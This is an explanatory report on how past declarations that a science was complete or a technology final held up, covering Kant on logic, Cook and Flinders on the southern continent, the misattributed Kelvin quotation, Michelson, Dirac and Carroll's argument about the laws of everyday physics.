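# How well past declarations of finished science and final technologies held up

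## What it means to call a science finished or a technology final

For centuries, scientists and philosophers have occasionally announced that a field of knowledge was complete or soon would be. Inventors and their admirers have similarly claimed that one device would replace every rival or leave nothing more to invent. Some of these announcements were wrong, some were right, and others were too vague to judge. A few of the most famous are apocryphal. Later writers collect them mostly for amusement and nearly always conclude that anyone who talks this way today will look just as silly in a hundred years, but the record is too mixed to support that conclusion.

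In 1787 Immanuel Kant wrote in the second preface to the *Critique of Pure Reason* that logic had not had to retrace a step since Aristotle and had been unable to advance one either, so that it was "to all appearance a closed and completed body of doctrine". Within a hundred years George Boole, Gottlob Frege and Charles Sanders Peirce had rebuilt the subject. Twentieth-century logicians treated Kant's remark as a joke, as Jens Lemanski recounts in *Why logic has not taken a step forward or backward* (2024).

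Twelve years before Kant wrote, James Cook finished a voyage round the Southern Ocean in search of the great southern continent that mapmakers had long drawn there. He concluded that no such continent could exist "unless near the pole, and out of the reach of navigation." The 1810 Encyclopaedia Britannica reprinted his words in its entry *Terra Australis Incognita* and described the matter as about as settled as it ever would be. Cook was right, since Antarctica lies in the region he had left open.

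Kant and Cook both thought their subjects had limits. Kant thought the scope of logic was precisely limited because reason deals only with itself there, so he called logic complete. Cook's ocean was also finite, but he was able to check its limits by sailing round it.

### The two kinds of claim and their parts

A completion claim is a statement that a field has found, or will soon find, everything important of a stated kind, whether laws, facts, problems or uses. Kant claimed that logic was already complete and that metaphysics, once his critique had put it in order, could "finish its work" and leave posterity nothing to add. A final-technology claim is a statement that one invention will replace all others of its kind, or end the need for further invention.

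Either sort of claim has four parts, and most quarrels about whether one came true are really quarrels about which parts the speaker meant.

The object of such a declaration is the thing there is supposed to be no more of. The biologist Gunther Stent, in a passage that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher quotes in his chapter *Cognitive Progress* (2003), wrote that genetics had all but reached its goal of understanding how organisms pass on hereditary information. He added that a science with its goal in view may still have a practically inexhaustible supply of events to study. The two statements are consistent because Stent was claiming that geneticists had the mechanism, not all the facts. The large amount of genetic data gathered since then therefore doesn't refute him.

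Rescher split the idea of a perfected science into four conditions, which Anna Starościc (2011) analyses in *Wyidealizowany status wiedzy naukowej w ujęciu Nicholasa Reschera*. Erotetic completeness means that scientists have answered every question they can properly ask. Predictive completeness means that they can foresee whatever is foreseeable, and pragmatic completeness that they can do whatever is doable. Temporal finality means that nothing of substance will change later. Rescher thought all four were unattainable. The split is useful even to someone who disagrees with him, because a field might meet one condition and fall far short of another. For example, scientists can know the laws that govern a protein and still be far from able to design a drug.

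A claim that a technology is final is about whatever the invention is supposed to displace. "This battery will replace all others" might mean all other batteries, all other ways of storing energy, or all further research on batteries.

The domain is the range of things, scales or conditions to which the claim applies. For example, a claim that a battery is final might mean that it beats its rivals in cars, or in wristwatches and submarines as well. Speakers omit the domain more often than any other part of the claim, and this is probably the most harmful omission. Rescher attributes it to scientists finding a pattern in the range of temperatures, pressures and speeds that their instruments can reach, and then projecting it everywhere. He points out that Newtonian calculations predicted eclipses very well, but that this didn't show classical physics was safe from revision.

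Sometimes a later reader has to work out the scope of a claim of completeness. The introduction to Cook's third voyage announced "a full knowledge of the whole circumference" of Australia. Some thirty years later, in *A Voyage to Terra Australis* (1814), Matthew Flinders had to explain why his own survey had been needed. Taken literally, the claim was false when it was printed, because the chart published with that same voyage showed much of the south coast as unknown. Flinders therefore concluded that the writer must have meant only the continent's general extent, and in that more generous sense the claim held.

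The deadline is the date by which the claim should have come true, or until which it should stay true. Many claims have no deadline, or use the word "ever", which is equivalent to having none.

Declarations also vary in how strongly they are asserted, from a guess to a certainty, but that strength is a poor guide to who was right. In *Proceedings after leaving the Isle of Georgia*, a chapter of his account of the voyage, Cook wrote in February 1775 that he firmly believed there was a tract of land near the Pole, and he was right. A few sentences later, with equal confidence, he was "bold enough to say" that no man would ever venture farther than he had and that nobody would ever explore the lands to the south. A sealer named James Weddell sailed farther south in 1823.

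Flinders made a claim similar to Cook's but left out the exception for land near the pole. He wrote that there was "no probability" that anyone would ever find another detached land of nearly equal size farther south than Australia, so he gave Australia the old name of the southern continent. Six years later, sailors sighted Antarctica, which is nearly twice as big as Australia. Cook's claim held up where Flinders's failed only because it included the exception.

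The journalist John Horgan made a modern claim of this kind that is specific enough to be shown wrong. His *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* (1996) argues that researchers had already mapped the universe in outline and found the basic forces that rule it. The claim covers great revelations and revolutions, not details, and it applies only to pure science, since he expressly sets applied science aside. He offers as "my guess" that the basic picture will look as sound in 100 or even 1,000 years as it did then.

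### One sentence, four verdicts

Suppose that a physicist in 1900 had said "physics is nearly finished". The sentence could have meant any of the following.

- Engineers who build bridges and steam engines already have every basic law they will need. This is a claim about applications in a small domain, and it held. Bridge designers still had painful things to learn about wind, some of them from the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows bridge in 1940, but what they learned was classical mechanics.
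- Newton's laws of motion are the final ones. Here the object is laws and the domain is everything that moves. It held within a narrower domain: the laws still serve for planets and footballs, and break down for electrons and for anything travelling near the speed of light.
- Experimenters have already met nearly every kind of phenomenon there is. As a claim about facts, this failed. Superconductivity turned up in 1911 and nuclear fission in 1938.
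- Physicists have solved the problems that matter. Nobody can score this without a list of the problems, drawn up in 1900, and the speaker gave none. An admirer can always say that whatever came later was a detail, and a critic that it was the whole point.

So the four words can't be judged right or wrong on their own. Anyone who quotes them as a blunder or defends them has chosen an interpretation.

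### Scoring

Five verdicts cover the cases.

A claim *held* if nothing has turned up against it as its author worded it. It *held within a narrower domain* if it proved true over part of the range claimed and false over the rest. Cook stated the exception to his claim about the southern continent himself, so the claim held. Most believers in Newton's laws stated no limits, and twentieth-century physicists had to add them, so their claim held within a narrower domain.

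A claim *failed* if something of the kind it ruled out turned up in the domain it covered, or if its deadline passed with the promised thing undone. Kant's claim that logic was finished failed, though Lemanski offers a serious defence of it. Lemanski points out that several people before Kant had tried to turn logic into a calculus, that their contemporaries had judged the attempts hopeless, and that Kant was reporting the informed opinion of his day. Lemanski adds that Kant meant something different by "progress" from what his later critics meant. Kant wasn't foolish to make the claim, but it still failed, because he described the job of logic as setting out the formal rules of all thought exhaustively, and Frege found formal rules that were not in Aristotle.

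A claim is *too vague to score* if no discovery could clearly count against it. Some claims were *never said*. The best-known example is the story of an American patent official who supposedly resigned because everything had been invented. Horgan calls it apocryphal, since no such official ever quit for that reason. An invented quotation is evidence about the people who repeat it, but it does not belong in a count of how often such claims come true.

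If a claim has no deadline, "held" can only mean "held so far", because a single discovery could refute the claim at any time but no amount of time can confirm it. Old claims have also had more time to fail than recent ones, which makes the recent ones look better.

### Four terms for weighing the record

A base rate is the share of similar past claims that came true. If a builder has finished three of his last ten jobs on the day he promised, the base rate for his promises is 30 per cent. A sensible customer starts from that figure when judging his next promise, however sincere it sounds.

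The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to give a base rate. An insurer pricing a policy for a careful nineteen-year-old can compare her with all drivers, with all teenagers, or with teenagers who have never had an accident, and will get a different price each time. The data don't determine which class is correct. Much of the argument over finished sciences is about which class to use. When critics told Horgan that physicists had thought the same a hundred years earlier, he replied that the story was a myth, and that the past century was no guide because such rapid progress may have been a fluke of economic, political and intellectual circumstances. In *Scientific Discovery and the End-of-History Fallacy*, the philosopher Thomas Nickles instead compares the 400 years since the Scientific Revolution with a possible 40,000 years of research to come, and thinks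 that people who foresee only routine work ahead have mostly failed to imagine that future. But he grants that one can sometimes rightly judge a particular specialty to be finished, which suggests that "a whole science" and "one specialty" should probably not share a reference class.

Selection bias distorts the record when people remember and quote failed claims more often than successful ones, or the reverse. Failed completion claims are funny, so they get into anthologies. Claims that came true become common knowledge and eventually stop looking like predictions. A failure rate calculated from famous quotations is therefore likely to be too high, and the size of the error can't be worked out from the quotations alone. Measuring it would require collecting claims without knowing how they turned out, for example by reading every presidential address to a learned society over fifty years.

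A closure test is a check, agreed in advance, that would show nothing in the domain is left to find. For example, a teacher with thirty names on her school trip register can stop looking for children once she has counted thirty back onto the bus. Part of logic got such a test long after Kant, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked in 1928 whether the standard rules of what is now called first-order logic were enough to derive every formula that is valid in it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that they were.

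A list can be declared complete only if people agree on what belongs on it. Stent gave geography as his example of a science with limits, and the continents look like an easy list to complete. But in *Zealandia*, Mortimer, Campbell and colleagues (2017) proposed a new one, made up of 4.9 million square kilometres of continental crust in the southwest Pacific. About 94 per cent of it is under water, though its highest point, Aoraki–Mount Cook, had always been in plain view. Their definition requires more than a million square kilometres of such crust with clear geological limits, and they concede that the line between a continent and a microcontinent may seem arbitrary. Nobody has the job of officially designating continents, as Science News Explores noted in *Is Zealandia a continent?* The claim that no continents remained to be found after Antarctica has held if a continent is a great expanse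 of dry land, but not if it is a great expanse of continental crust.

### Why the record matters for AI

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some who expect it also make a completion claim, that it will finish whole sciences, or a final-technology claim, that it will be what the mathematician I. J. Good called the last invention, a machine able to do all further inventing in place of people. Sceptics tend to answer with the old quotations, a reference class that they have seldom examined and that selection bias has certainly shaped. Believers tend to reply that this time is different, but they need to say what is different, and about which object and domain, because "AI will finish physics" has at least as many readings as the sentence from 1900.

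## Physics before 1905: what was said and what was invented later

People who think declarations of completeness always fail usually start with physics in 1900. In the familiar story, late nineteenth-century physicists believed their subject was almost finished. Then came Max Planck's quantum of energy in 1900 and Albert Einstein's papers on light and relativity in 1905. The physicist usually quoted for the old view is William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, a Briton famous for his work on heat and the Atlantic telegraph. He supposedly told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1900 that "there is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", and that only more and more precise measurement remained.

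Nobody has found a source for the remark, attributed to Kelvin, that physics had nothing new left to discover and only more precise measurement remained. *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes on Discovery*, a page on Today in Science History, reports that its compiler and Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson both searched for one without success. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) states that the claim appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings. In his 1871 presidential address to the British Association, Kelvin said that nearly all the grandest discoveries had been rewards for accurate measurement and patient sifting of numbers. He therefore saw precise measurement as a way to find new things, which is close to the opposite of the view in the false quotation.

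Other physicists of the period did say similar things. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) reprints the main passages, including the sentences that later writers tend to cut.

### An opinion that Maxwell rejected

The idea that physics was nearly finished was circulating by 1871. In October of that year James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the modern theory of electromagnetism, opened a new course at Cambridge with his *Introductory Lecture on Experimental Physics*. He observed that modern experiments consist mainly of measurements. This was so obvious, he said, that an opinion "seems to have got abroad" that physicists would soon have rough values for all the great constants, and could then only carry the measurements "to another place of decimals".

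Maxwell went on to reject this opinion, although he seems to endorse it when the quotation stops there. If it were true, he said, the new laboratory would belong with the country's workshops rather than in a university. He conceded that earlier scientists might have found most of what was valuable in fields open to rough observation. But he argued that measuring familiar quantities more precisely also prepares the way into new fields that cruder methods would never have reached.

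Maxwell's example was the earth's magnetism. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Wilhelm Weber had organised observers across Europe to read a suspended magnet at agreed times. Maxwell credited the improved readings with opening up research that earlier observers had hardly suspected, including the study of magnetic storms and of a slow change in the whole field whose cause was "entirely unknown". Weber then applied the new methods of measuring force to electricity.

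Maxwell's 1871 lecture is good evidence that somebody held the opinion at the time, though he didn't say who. He may have exaggerated how common it was, since he was defending an expensive laboratory and needed a view to argue against.

### Jolly's advice and a "dead subject"

Planck entered the University of Munich in the mid-1870s and asked the physics professor, Philipp von Jolly, about the prospects of the subject. He recalled the answer in a guest lecture there in December 1924, printed in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949). Jolly had described physics as a highly developed, almost fully mature science, crowned by the discovery that energy is conserved, which would probably soon take its final, stable form. He said physicists might still find a few specks of dust or small bubbles to examine, but the structure stood fairly firm. In his view, theoretical physics was visibly nearing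 the completeness geometry had had for centuries.

In this passage Jolly only describes the state of physics. He does not tell Planck to avoid the field, although popular accounts usually say he did, and a student could easily have taken the hint. Planck was also recalling a private conversation from fifty years earlier, after his own work had contradicted Jolly's description. He added that physics already had some dark spots at the time. No one could explain the behaviour of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Cathode rays, which appear when a current passes through a nearly empty glass tube, puzzled both experimenters and theorists. J. J. Thomson showed in 1897 that they were streams of particles, now called electrons.

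The comparison with geometry was also unlucky, because by the 1870s mathematicians had known for decades that consistent geometries other than Euclid's exist. Einstein later needed one of them for his theory of gravitation.

The American physicist Robert Millikan had a similar memory of New York in 1894, when he shared a flat with four other Columbia graduate students, one in medicine and three in sociology and political science. They teased him continually for sticking to a "finished" and even a "dead subject" when the social sciences were just opening up. None of them studied physics, so the story is evidence of the subject's reputation among clever outsiders, but only weak evidence of what physicists believed.

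### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

Albert Michelson, known for his precise measurements of light, made the clearest claim by a leading physicist that physics was nearly complete. He spoke in July 1894 at the opening of the University of Chicago's Ryerson Physical Laboratory. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he said it is "never safe to affirm" that the future holds no marvels more astonishing than those of the past, but it seemed probable to him that "most of the grand underlying principles" were firmly established. He expected further advances to come chiefly from applying those principles rigorously to everything physicists observe. He then cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" for the remark that the future truths of physical science lie in the sixth place of decimals.

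Michelson made that remark to justify buying good instruments, though it sounds like resignation in anthologies. He said that twenty years earlier an error of a thousandth of an inch had been considered negligible outside scientific work, but that it could now decide whether an engine succeeded or failed. His most important reason for precise work was that science could not keep advancing without it.

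Millikan, who was in the audience, guessed that the eminent physicist was Kelvin. Montambaux doubts it and wonders whether it was Maxwell. The remark would suit either man, because both had argued in 1871 that precise measurement leads to discovery.

Michelson put the claim more bluntly in his book *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), writing that the more important fundamental laws and facts of physics "have all been discovered" and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Physics World's *When physics was 'made in the USA'*, a review of a history of American physics, dates these words to 1899. By either date, X-rays (1895), radioactivity (1896) and the electron (1897) had been discovered since his Chicago address, yet he had become more confident.

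In the book's next sentence, Michelson added that most of the laws nevertheless have apparent exceptions, especially when experimenters push their observations to extremes. He thought that studying an exception would almost surely leave the law intact and reveal another fact or law that explained the discrepancy. His examples included Neptune, which astronomers found because Urbain Le Verrier noticed small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and argon, which Lord Rayleigh tracked down from tiny anomalies in the weight of nitrogen. Michelson therefore predicted a great many discoveries, but he expected all of them to fit inside the existing framework.

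### Kelvin's two clouds

Kelvin made his actual remarks on the state of physics in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900. He published an enlarged text as *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (1901). He said that two clouds obscured the beauty and clearness of the dynamical theory, by which he meant the view that heat and light are both forms of motion.

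One of the "clouds" Kelvin saw over physics was the motion of the earth through the ether. To carry light waves as physicists understood them, the ether had to behave like an elastic solid, yet the earth moves through it at 30 kilometres a second without slowing down. Kelvin proposed that ether and atoms can occupy the same space, so that the ether streams freely through the planet. But Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for that stream in 1887, by comparing light sent along the direction of the earth's motion with light sent across it, and had found no sign of it. Kelvin could see no flaw in their experiment. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that moving bodies might shrink very slightly in the direction of travel, enough to hide the effect. Kelvin put the shrinkage at one part in a hundred million, the square of the ratio of the earth's speed to that of light.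 The modern figure is half that. He called the suggestion brilliant but still judged the cloud "very dense".

He spent far longer on the other cloud, the equipartition of energy. Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had argued that in matter at a steady temperature, energy spreads equally over all the independent ways its parts can hold it. In modern notation, each way holds *RT*/2 per mole of gas, where *T* is the temperature and *R* is a constant shared by all dilute gases. The specific heat at constant volume, *C*, is the energy needed to warm a mole of gas by one degree, so each way should add *R*/2 to it.

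For a gas of single atoms this works well. An atom can move in three directions, which gives 3*R*/2, and experimenters measured about that. Nitrogen and oxygen have molecules of two atoms, which one can picture as two balls joined by a spring. Such a molecule has

- three directions in which to travel,
- two axes about which to tumble,
- one vibration along the spring, which counts twice because a spring stores energy both in its motion and in its stretching.

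That makes seven ways, so *C* should be 7*R*/2. The measured value was about 5*R*/2.

Kelvin made the same comparison using *k*, the ratio of a gas's specific heat at constant pressure to that at constant volume, which he could get from the speed of sound. Since *k* − 1 equals *R*/*C*, seven ways of holding energy give 2/7, or 0.2857. The experimental figure for air was 0.406, which corresponds to a specific heat of about 2.46*R*. Kelvin said this was enough "to absolutely disprove" the doctrine.

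The problem was worse for bigger molecules, which can vibrate in more ways. Their specific heats should have risen with size but, as Montambaux explains, stayed roughly the same. Kelvin thought even the single-atom gases were a problem. Argon, helium, krypton and mercury vapour all give off light at many separate wavelengths, which he took to mean that their atoms could vibrate in many ways. Each vibration should have had a share of the energy, but the measured specific heats left almost none for vibration.

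Einstein's 1907 paper on the specific heat of solids contained the idea needed to explain the discrepancy. If a vibration can take up energy only in steps of a certain size, and the typical energy of a collision is much smaller than one step, the vibration hardly ever starts. In air at room temperature, the bond between a molecule's two atoms is therefore effectively rigid, and the molecule has five active degrees of freedom instead of seven.

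Kelvin was therefore right about where physics was in trouble, but he had much less idea how to fix it. He blamed the equipartition problem on the proof of the theorem, when the main fault lay in the mechanics from which the proof started. For the ether problem, he proposed a better model of the ether. Passon adds that by 1900 Kelvin was 75 and out of step with younger physicists, having never accepted a central part of Maxwell's theory. Even if he had announced the end of physics, his view would not have represented the profession well.

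### How the lecture turned into a blunder

Passon searched textbooks and popular science books for references to the clouds lecture and found thirteen, all inaccurate in some way. Twelve named black-body radiation, the glow of a hot and perfectly absorbing body, as one of the clouds, although Kelvin never mentioned it. He could hardly have done so, since Rayleigh first applied equipartition to that radiation in June 1900, two months after the lecture. Louis de Broglie made the same mistake in his doctoral thesis of 1924. The sample is small, and Passon found that historians nearly always describe the lecture correctly, so the errors come mostly from physicists and science writers.

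Some of these writers also call the clouds "small", though Kelvin didn't, and he gave no sign of expecting a quick solution. Passon thinks the embellishments survive because they make the revolution more dramatic, since relativity and quantum theory seem to come without warning if physics was complete except for two small flaws.

The quotation about nothing new being left probably has more than one source. OpenMind's *Lord Kelvin and the End of Physics, Which He Never Predicted* (2019) traces it to the clouds lecture. Passon mentions a suggestion that it is Michelson's sentence about fundamental laws, later credited to the more famous Kelvin. Millikan's guess about the eminent physicist may have contributed to that change. By the late 1940s, the remark was widely quoted as Kelvin's at Cambridge, where a friend of the physicist Steven Weinberg heard it as a student.

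### How many physicists believed it

Historians disagree about whether Michelson was typical. Lawrence Badash, in *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (1972), collected such statements and concluded that the feeling was real, though far from universal. Stephen Brush was more sceptical. In a short 1969 piece, which he summarises in the annotated list *Publications of Stephen G. Brush*, he asked who Michelson's eminent physicist was and whether the idea accurately described physics in the 1890s. According to Horgan, Brush called the "Victorian calm" in physics a "myth". Horgan adds that physicists at the time were still debating whether atoms exist.

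*The Cultural Contradictions of Modern Science* (The Hedgehog Review, 2016) describes the mood around the 1900 international physics congress in Paris as acutely anxious. X-rays, radioactivity and the attacks on the ether had made scientists wonder whether any theory could count as permanent knowledge. The Physics World reviewer, however, says in Michelson's defence that many others shared his "physics of decimal places".

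Weinberg took a middle position in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He could not find the famous remark in Kelvin's collected speeches, but he saw plenty of other evidence for a "widespread, though not universal" complacency. In the passage that Montambaux reprints, that evidence consists of Michelson's address and the recollections of Planck and Millikan. This shows that the belief existed and that at least one first-rate physicist stated it in print. It can't show how widespread the belief was, since people remembered and retold these stories because of what happened next.

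The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Badash's witnesses were mostly talking about principles, while the quarrel over atoms was about what matter is made of. A physicist could argue fiercely about atoms and still expect the conservation of energy and Maxwell's equations to survive whichever side won.

### Which claims held

Kelvin never made the declaration attributed to him, so this report doesn't count it. The remaining cases are the anonymous opinion Maxwell reported, Jolly's forecast and Michelson's published claims.

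The anonymous opinion was wrong because physicists' list of constants was incomplete. They did go on to measure the constants they knew about in 1871, but in 1899 Planck noticed that the best formula for black-body radiation contained a constant of nature that no one had recognised before. This constant, now called Planck's constant, sets the size of the energy steps in quantum theory.

Jolly's forecast that physics would settle into its final form also failed, assuming Planck remembered it correctly. However, the conservation of energy, the discovery that had so impressed Jolly, still holds.

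Michelson's claim in 1894 that most of the principles of physics had been established did not hold up well. He expected further advances to come chiefly from applying known principles, but within about thirty years physicists had produced relativity and quantum mechanics, which introduced new ones. The word "most" gives him a partial defence, since laws such as those of thermodynamics and electromagnetism survived. His 1903 version, which said "all", is harder to defend.

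Michelson was more accurate in predicting that careful measurement under extreme conditions would lead to great discoveries. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for black-body radiation that fitted the existing measurements very well. In 1900 experimenters in Berlin extended the measurements to lower frequencies and found more radiation than Wien's formula allowed. One of them, Heinrich Rubens, told Planck about it on 7 October. Twelve days later Planck presented a corrected formula, and in December he derived it by assuming that energy is exchanged in finite amounts. His formula replaces Wien's factor e^(−*x*) with 1/(e^*x* − 1), where *x* is proportional to frequency divided by temperature. At *x* = 5 the two differ by 0.7 per cent, but at *x* = 1 Planck's is 58 per cent larger, so the discrepancy could be detected without measuring to the sixth decimal place.

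Other discoveries fit Michelson's rule badly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays because a screen glowed unexpectedly, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity because a photographic plate had darkened in a drawer. The predicted specific heat of air was wrong in the first digit, and physicists had known about the problem for decades. Michelson's experiment with Morley was very precise, and relativity explains its result, but Passon notes that it played no essential part in Einstein's development of the theory. Michelson had expected precise measurement to produce most discoveries, but it was only one important source of them.

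Michelson was also wrong to expect that the laws would survive their exceptions. Le Verrier, whose work on Uranus was Michelson's best example, had also found a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. He again proposed an unseen planet, this time close to the sun, but astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it. In 1915 Einstein showed that the discrepancy, about 43 seconds of arc per century, followed from his new theory of gravitation, which replaced Newton's.

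## Claims that the basic laws of nature are known

In his inaugural lecture as Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge on 29 April 1980, Stephen Hawking claimed that physicists already knew the laws governing everything people experience in everyday life. He also claimed that by the end of the century they might have a complete theory, one that "would describe all possible observations". The first claim has held so far, but the century ended without a complete theory. Hawking later reprinted the lecture in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994).

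When Michelson wrote that physicists had discovered all the important laws, he treated two claims as one, though they need different evidence. To show that they know the laws of a limited domain, physicists must show that nothing undiscovered interferes with what happens inside it. To show that they know all the laws, they must also show that there is nothing left to discover outside that domain.

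### Dirac and the laws of chemistry

Paul Dirac made the classic version of the narrower claim in *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems* (1929), when quantum mechanics was about four years old. He wrote that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty lay in applying them exactly, which led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble".

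Hawking later exaggerated the remark. In 1980 he said Dirac had described his own equation for the electron as the basis of "most of physics and all of chemistry", and in the lecture *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002) he added biology. Dirac's 1929 remark relied on a simpler theory, which ignored relativity and considered only the electric forces between electrons and nuclei. He admitted that quantum mechanics did not yet fit properly with relativity, but said this mattered only for fast particles and could usually be ignored for ordinary atoms and molecules.

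That claim was too strong for heavy atoms, whose inner electrons move at a large fraction of the speed of light. Gold would look silvery if relativity had no effect on its electrons. But the correction follows from the equation Dirac had published in 1928, so chemists didn't need a new law.

One of the best tests came in the 1960s, when Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart. Their figure was about one part in ten thousand higher than Gerhard Herzberg's measurement. Herzberg measured again and in 1970 reported a value that agreed with the calculation.

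Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, says he became more sceptical that physicists could describe everything mathematically when he learned that Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, has an exact solution for hydrogen but not for helium. But the lack of an exact solution only means that nobody can write the answer as a neat formula. Theorists have computed the lowest energy that the equation gives for helium to more than thirty decimal places. Helium is a good example of Dirac's claim that the laws were known but the equations were hard to solve.

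### Why undiscovered particles hardly affect everyday matter

Dirac could show that the known forces were enough to explain some chemistry, but he had no way to rule out an unknown force also being at work. Quantum field theory, which treats every kind of particle as a vibration of a field filling all space, later gave physicists a partial way to do so. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) uses the theory to argue that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life.

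Carroll's argument depends on the energy of individual particles, measured in electronvolts (eV). Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and a proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of energy from the bullet's motion. He sets the upper limit of everyday life at 10⁹ eV, high enough to include the nuclear reactions in the sun. Physicists have explored particle collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV. The theory they tested there, which he calls the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is fairly weak.

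Carroll first argues that the laws at these energies must take the form of a quantum field theory, whatever lies beneath them. Steven Weinberg had argued that four assumptions suffice for this:

- quantum mechanics is correct,
- special relativity is correct,
- widely separated experiments don't affect each other,
- the world contains particles at low energies.

Even if space is grainy or particles are tiny strings, experimenters at low energies would still see fields. Carroll acknowledges that nobody has proved this rigorously.

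Physicists then choose a cutoff energy, Λ, above which the theory is not meant to apply. Unknown physics above the cutoff can change the constants in the equations, but physicists measure those anyway. It can also add new terms, each divided by a power of Λ. A term divided by Λ² typically changes a process of energy *E* by a fraction of about (*E*/Λ)². With Λ at 10¹¹ eV, the change is one part in 10²⁰ for a chemical reaction at 10 eV and one part in 10,000 at the top of Carroll's everyday range. The estimate assumes that the number multiplying each term is near one, which Carroll says is the case in models where theorists can calculate it.

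Even a tiny effect is noticeable if no other force produces it. Beta decay, a common form of radioactivity, comes from a particle with a mass of 8 × 10¹⁰ eV, and by the same estimate it should be extremely weak at nuclear energies. Physicists noticed it in the 1890s because no other force turns a neutron into a proton. So the argument from size has to be backed up by direct searches.

Many of these searches use colliders because of a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, the mathematics that describes the bounce also describes an electron and its antiparticle annihilating to produce an X and an anti-X. A collider can therefore make any particle that can bounce off electrons.

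Even if X escaped the detector unseen, experimenters could detect it indirectly. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, they measured how the Z boson, a heavy and short-lived particle, decays. Any extra kind of particle it could decay into would shorten its life and so widen the spread of its measured energies. Expressed as a number of kinds of neutrino, the result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Physicists already knew of three kinds, and a fourth would have changed the result by more than 120 times the stated uncertainty. Carroll concludes that there is no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact very weakly. Some ten trillion cross every square centimetre each second, and only about one in a lifetime interacts with a given person's body.

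Any particles too heavy for colliders to produce would have to be rare, or their combined mass would exceed that of the dark matter astronomers infer from its gravity. The limit on their number falls as their mass rises. For particles with a mass of 10¹¹ eV, it is about three per litre, compared with about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of water.

That leaves very light particles that barely interact individually but whose effects add up over a large object, as gravity's do. Experimenters look for such a "fifth force" by measuring tiny attractions between objects made of different materials. They have found that any new force with a range of a millimetre or more must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. The gravitational pull between two 70-kilogram people a metre apart equals the weight of about a thirtieth of a milligram, and a thousandth of that is too weak to carry thoughts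 between them. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, experiments haven't ruled out a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but stray electric forces would still swamp it.

A quantum field theory comes with an energy below which it should work, even in situations that nobody has tried. The inverse-square law of gravity has no such limit, so Newton's followers couldn't tell from it whether it would fail at high speeds, over long distances or in weak fields. The energy limit is nearer to a closure test than anything Michelson had, though Carroll says it isn't a proof.

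Carroll lists several ways the claim could be wrong. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produced it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles didn't. He knows of no careful search for such a force and sees little reason to make one. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern instead of being random, or the world might not be entirely physical.

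*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions a more basic assumption, that the behaviour of large things depends on the behaviour of small ones. People formed this assumption from everyday things such as cloth, which is made of threads, and then found that it held down to atoms. But quantum mechanics has overturned other such intuitions. The objection is strongest at scales far smaller than atoms, where Carroll claims least. However, the paper also cites an argument that quantum effects undermine the assumption even in chemistry, which would count against both Carroll and Dirac if correct.

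Carroll expects physicists to find more particles and forces, and he takes no position on how close they are to a final theory. He also concludes that new fundamental particles will probably have no technological uses for the foreseeable future, which is a separate and riskier claim. He thinks the last new particle to have any was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

### Known laws and unknown behaviour

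Philip Anderson, an American physicist who studied solids, accepted in *More Is Different* (1972) that everything obeys the same few basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that as systems get larger, they behave in new ways that scientists need new concepts to understand.

Superconductivity illustrates Dirac's point. Experimenters discovered in 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold. By Dirac's account, physicists knew the relevant laws by 1929, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer didn't explain how the effect arises until 1957. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a new class of superconductors, whose existence nobody had deduced from the equations. These work at much higher temperatures, and the 1957 explanation doesn't cover them.

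Robert Laughlin and David Pines took the argument further in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They wrote down the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei and agreed that it governs the everyday world, but pointed out that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. The equation is hard to solve because it describes all the electrons jointly. If a computer records positions on a grid with 100 points in each direction, describing one electron takes 100³, or a million, numbers. Describing the ten electrons in a water molecule takes a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰, and the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

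Chemists do calculate the properties of water, using approximations of the kind Dirac called for in his next sentence. But they have to check these approximations against experiments, and the methods often fail in materials whose electrons affect each other strongly. Laughlin and Pines also made the subtler point that an approximate calculation starting from individual atoms would be a hopeless way to discover some phenomena. For example, in a thin, cold semiconductor in a strong magnetic field, electrical resistance takes values set only by Planck's constant and the charge of the electron, with extraordinary precision, even if the sample is impure.

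*Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) replies to Anderson that more is different, "but only because our computers will never be big enough". This concedes his practical point, because if computers will never be big enough, scientists will always need the other concepts, whether or not these are shortcuts in principle.

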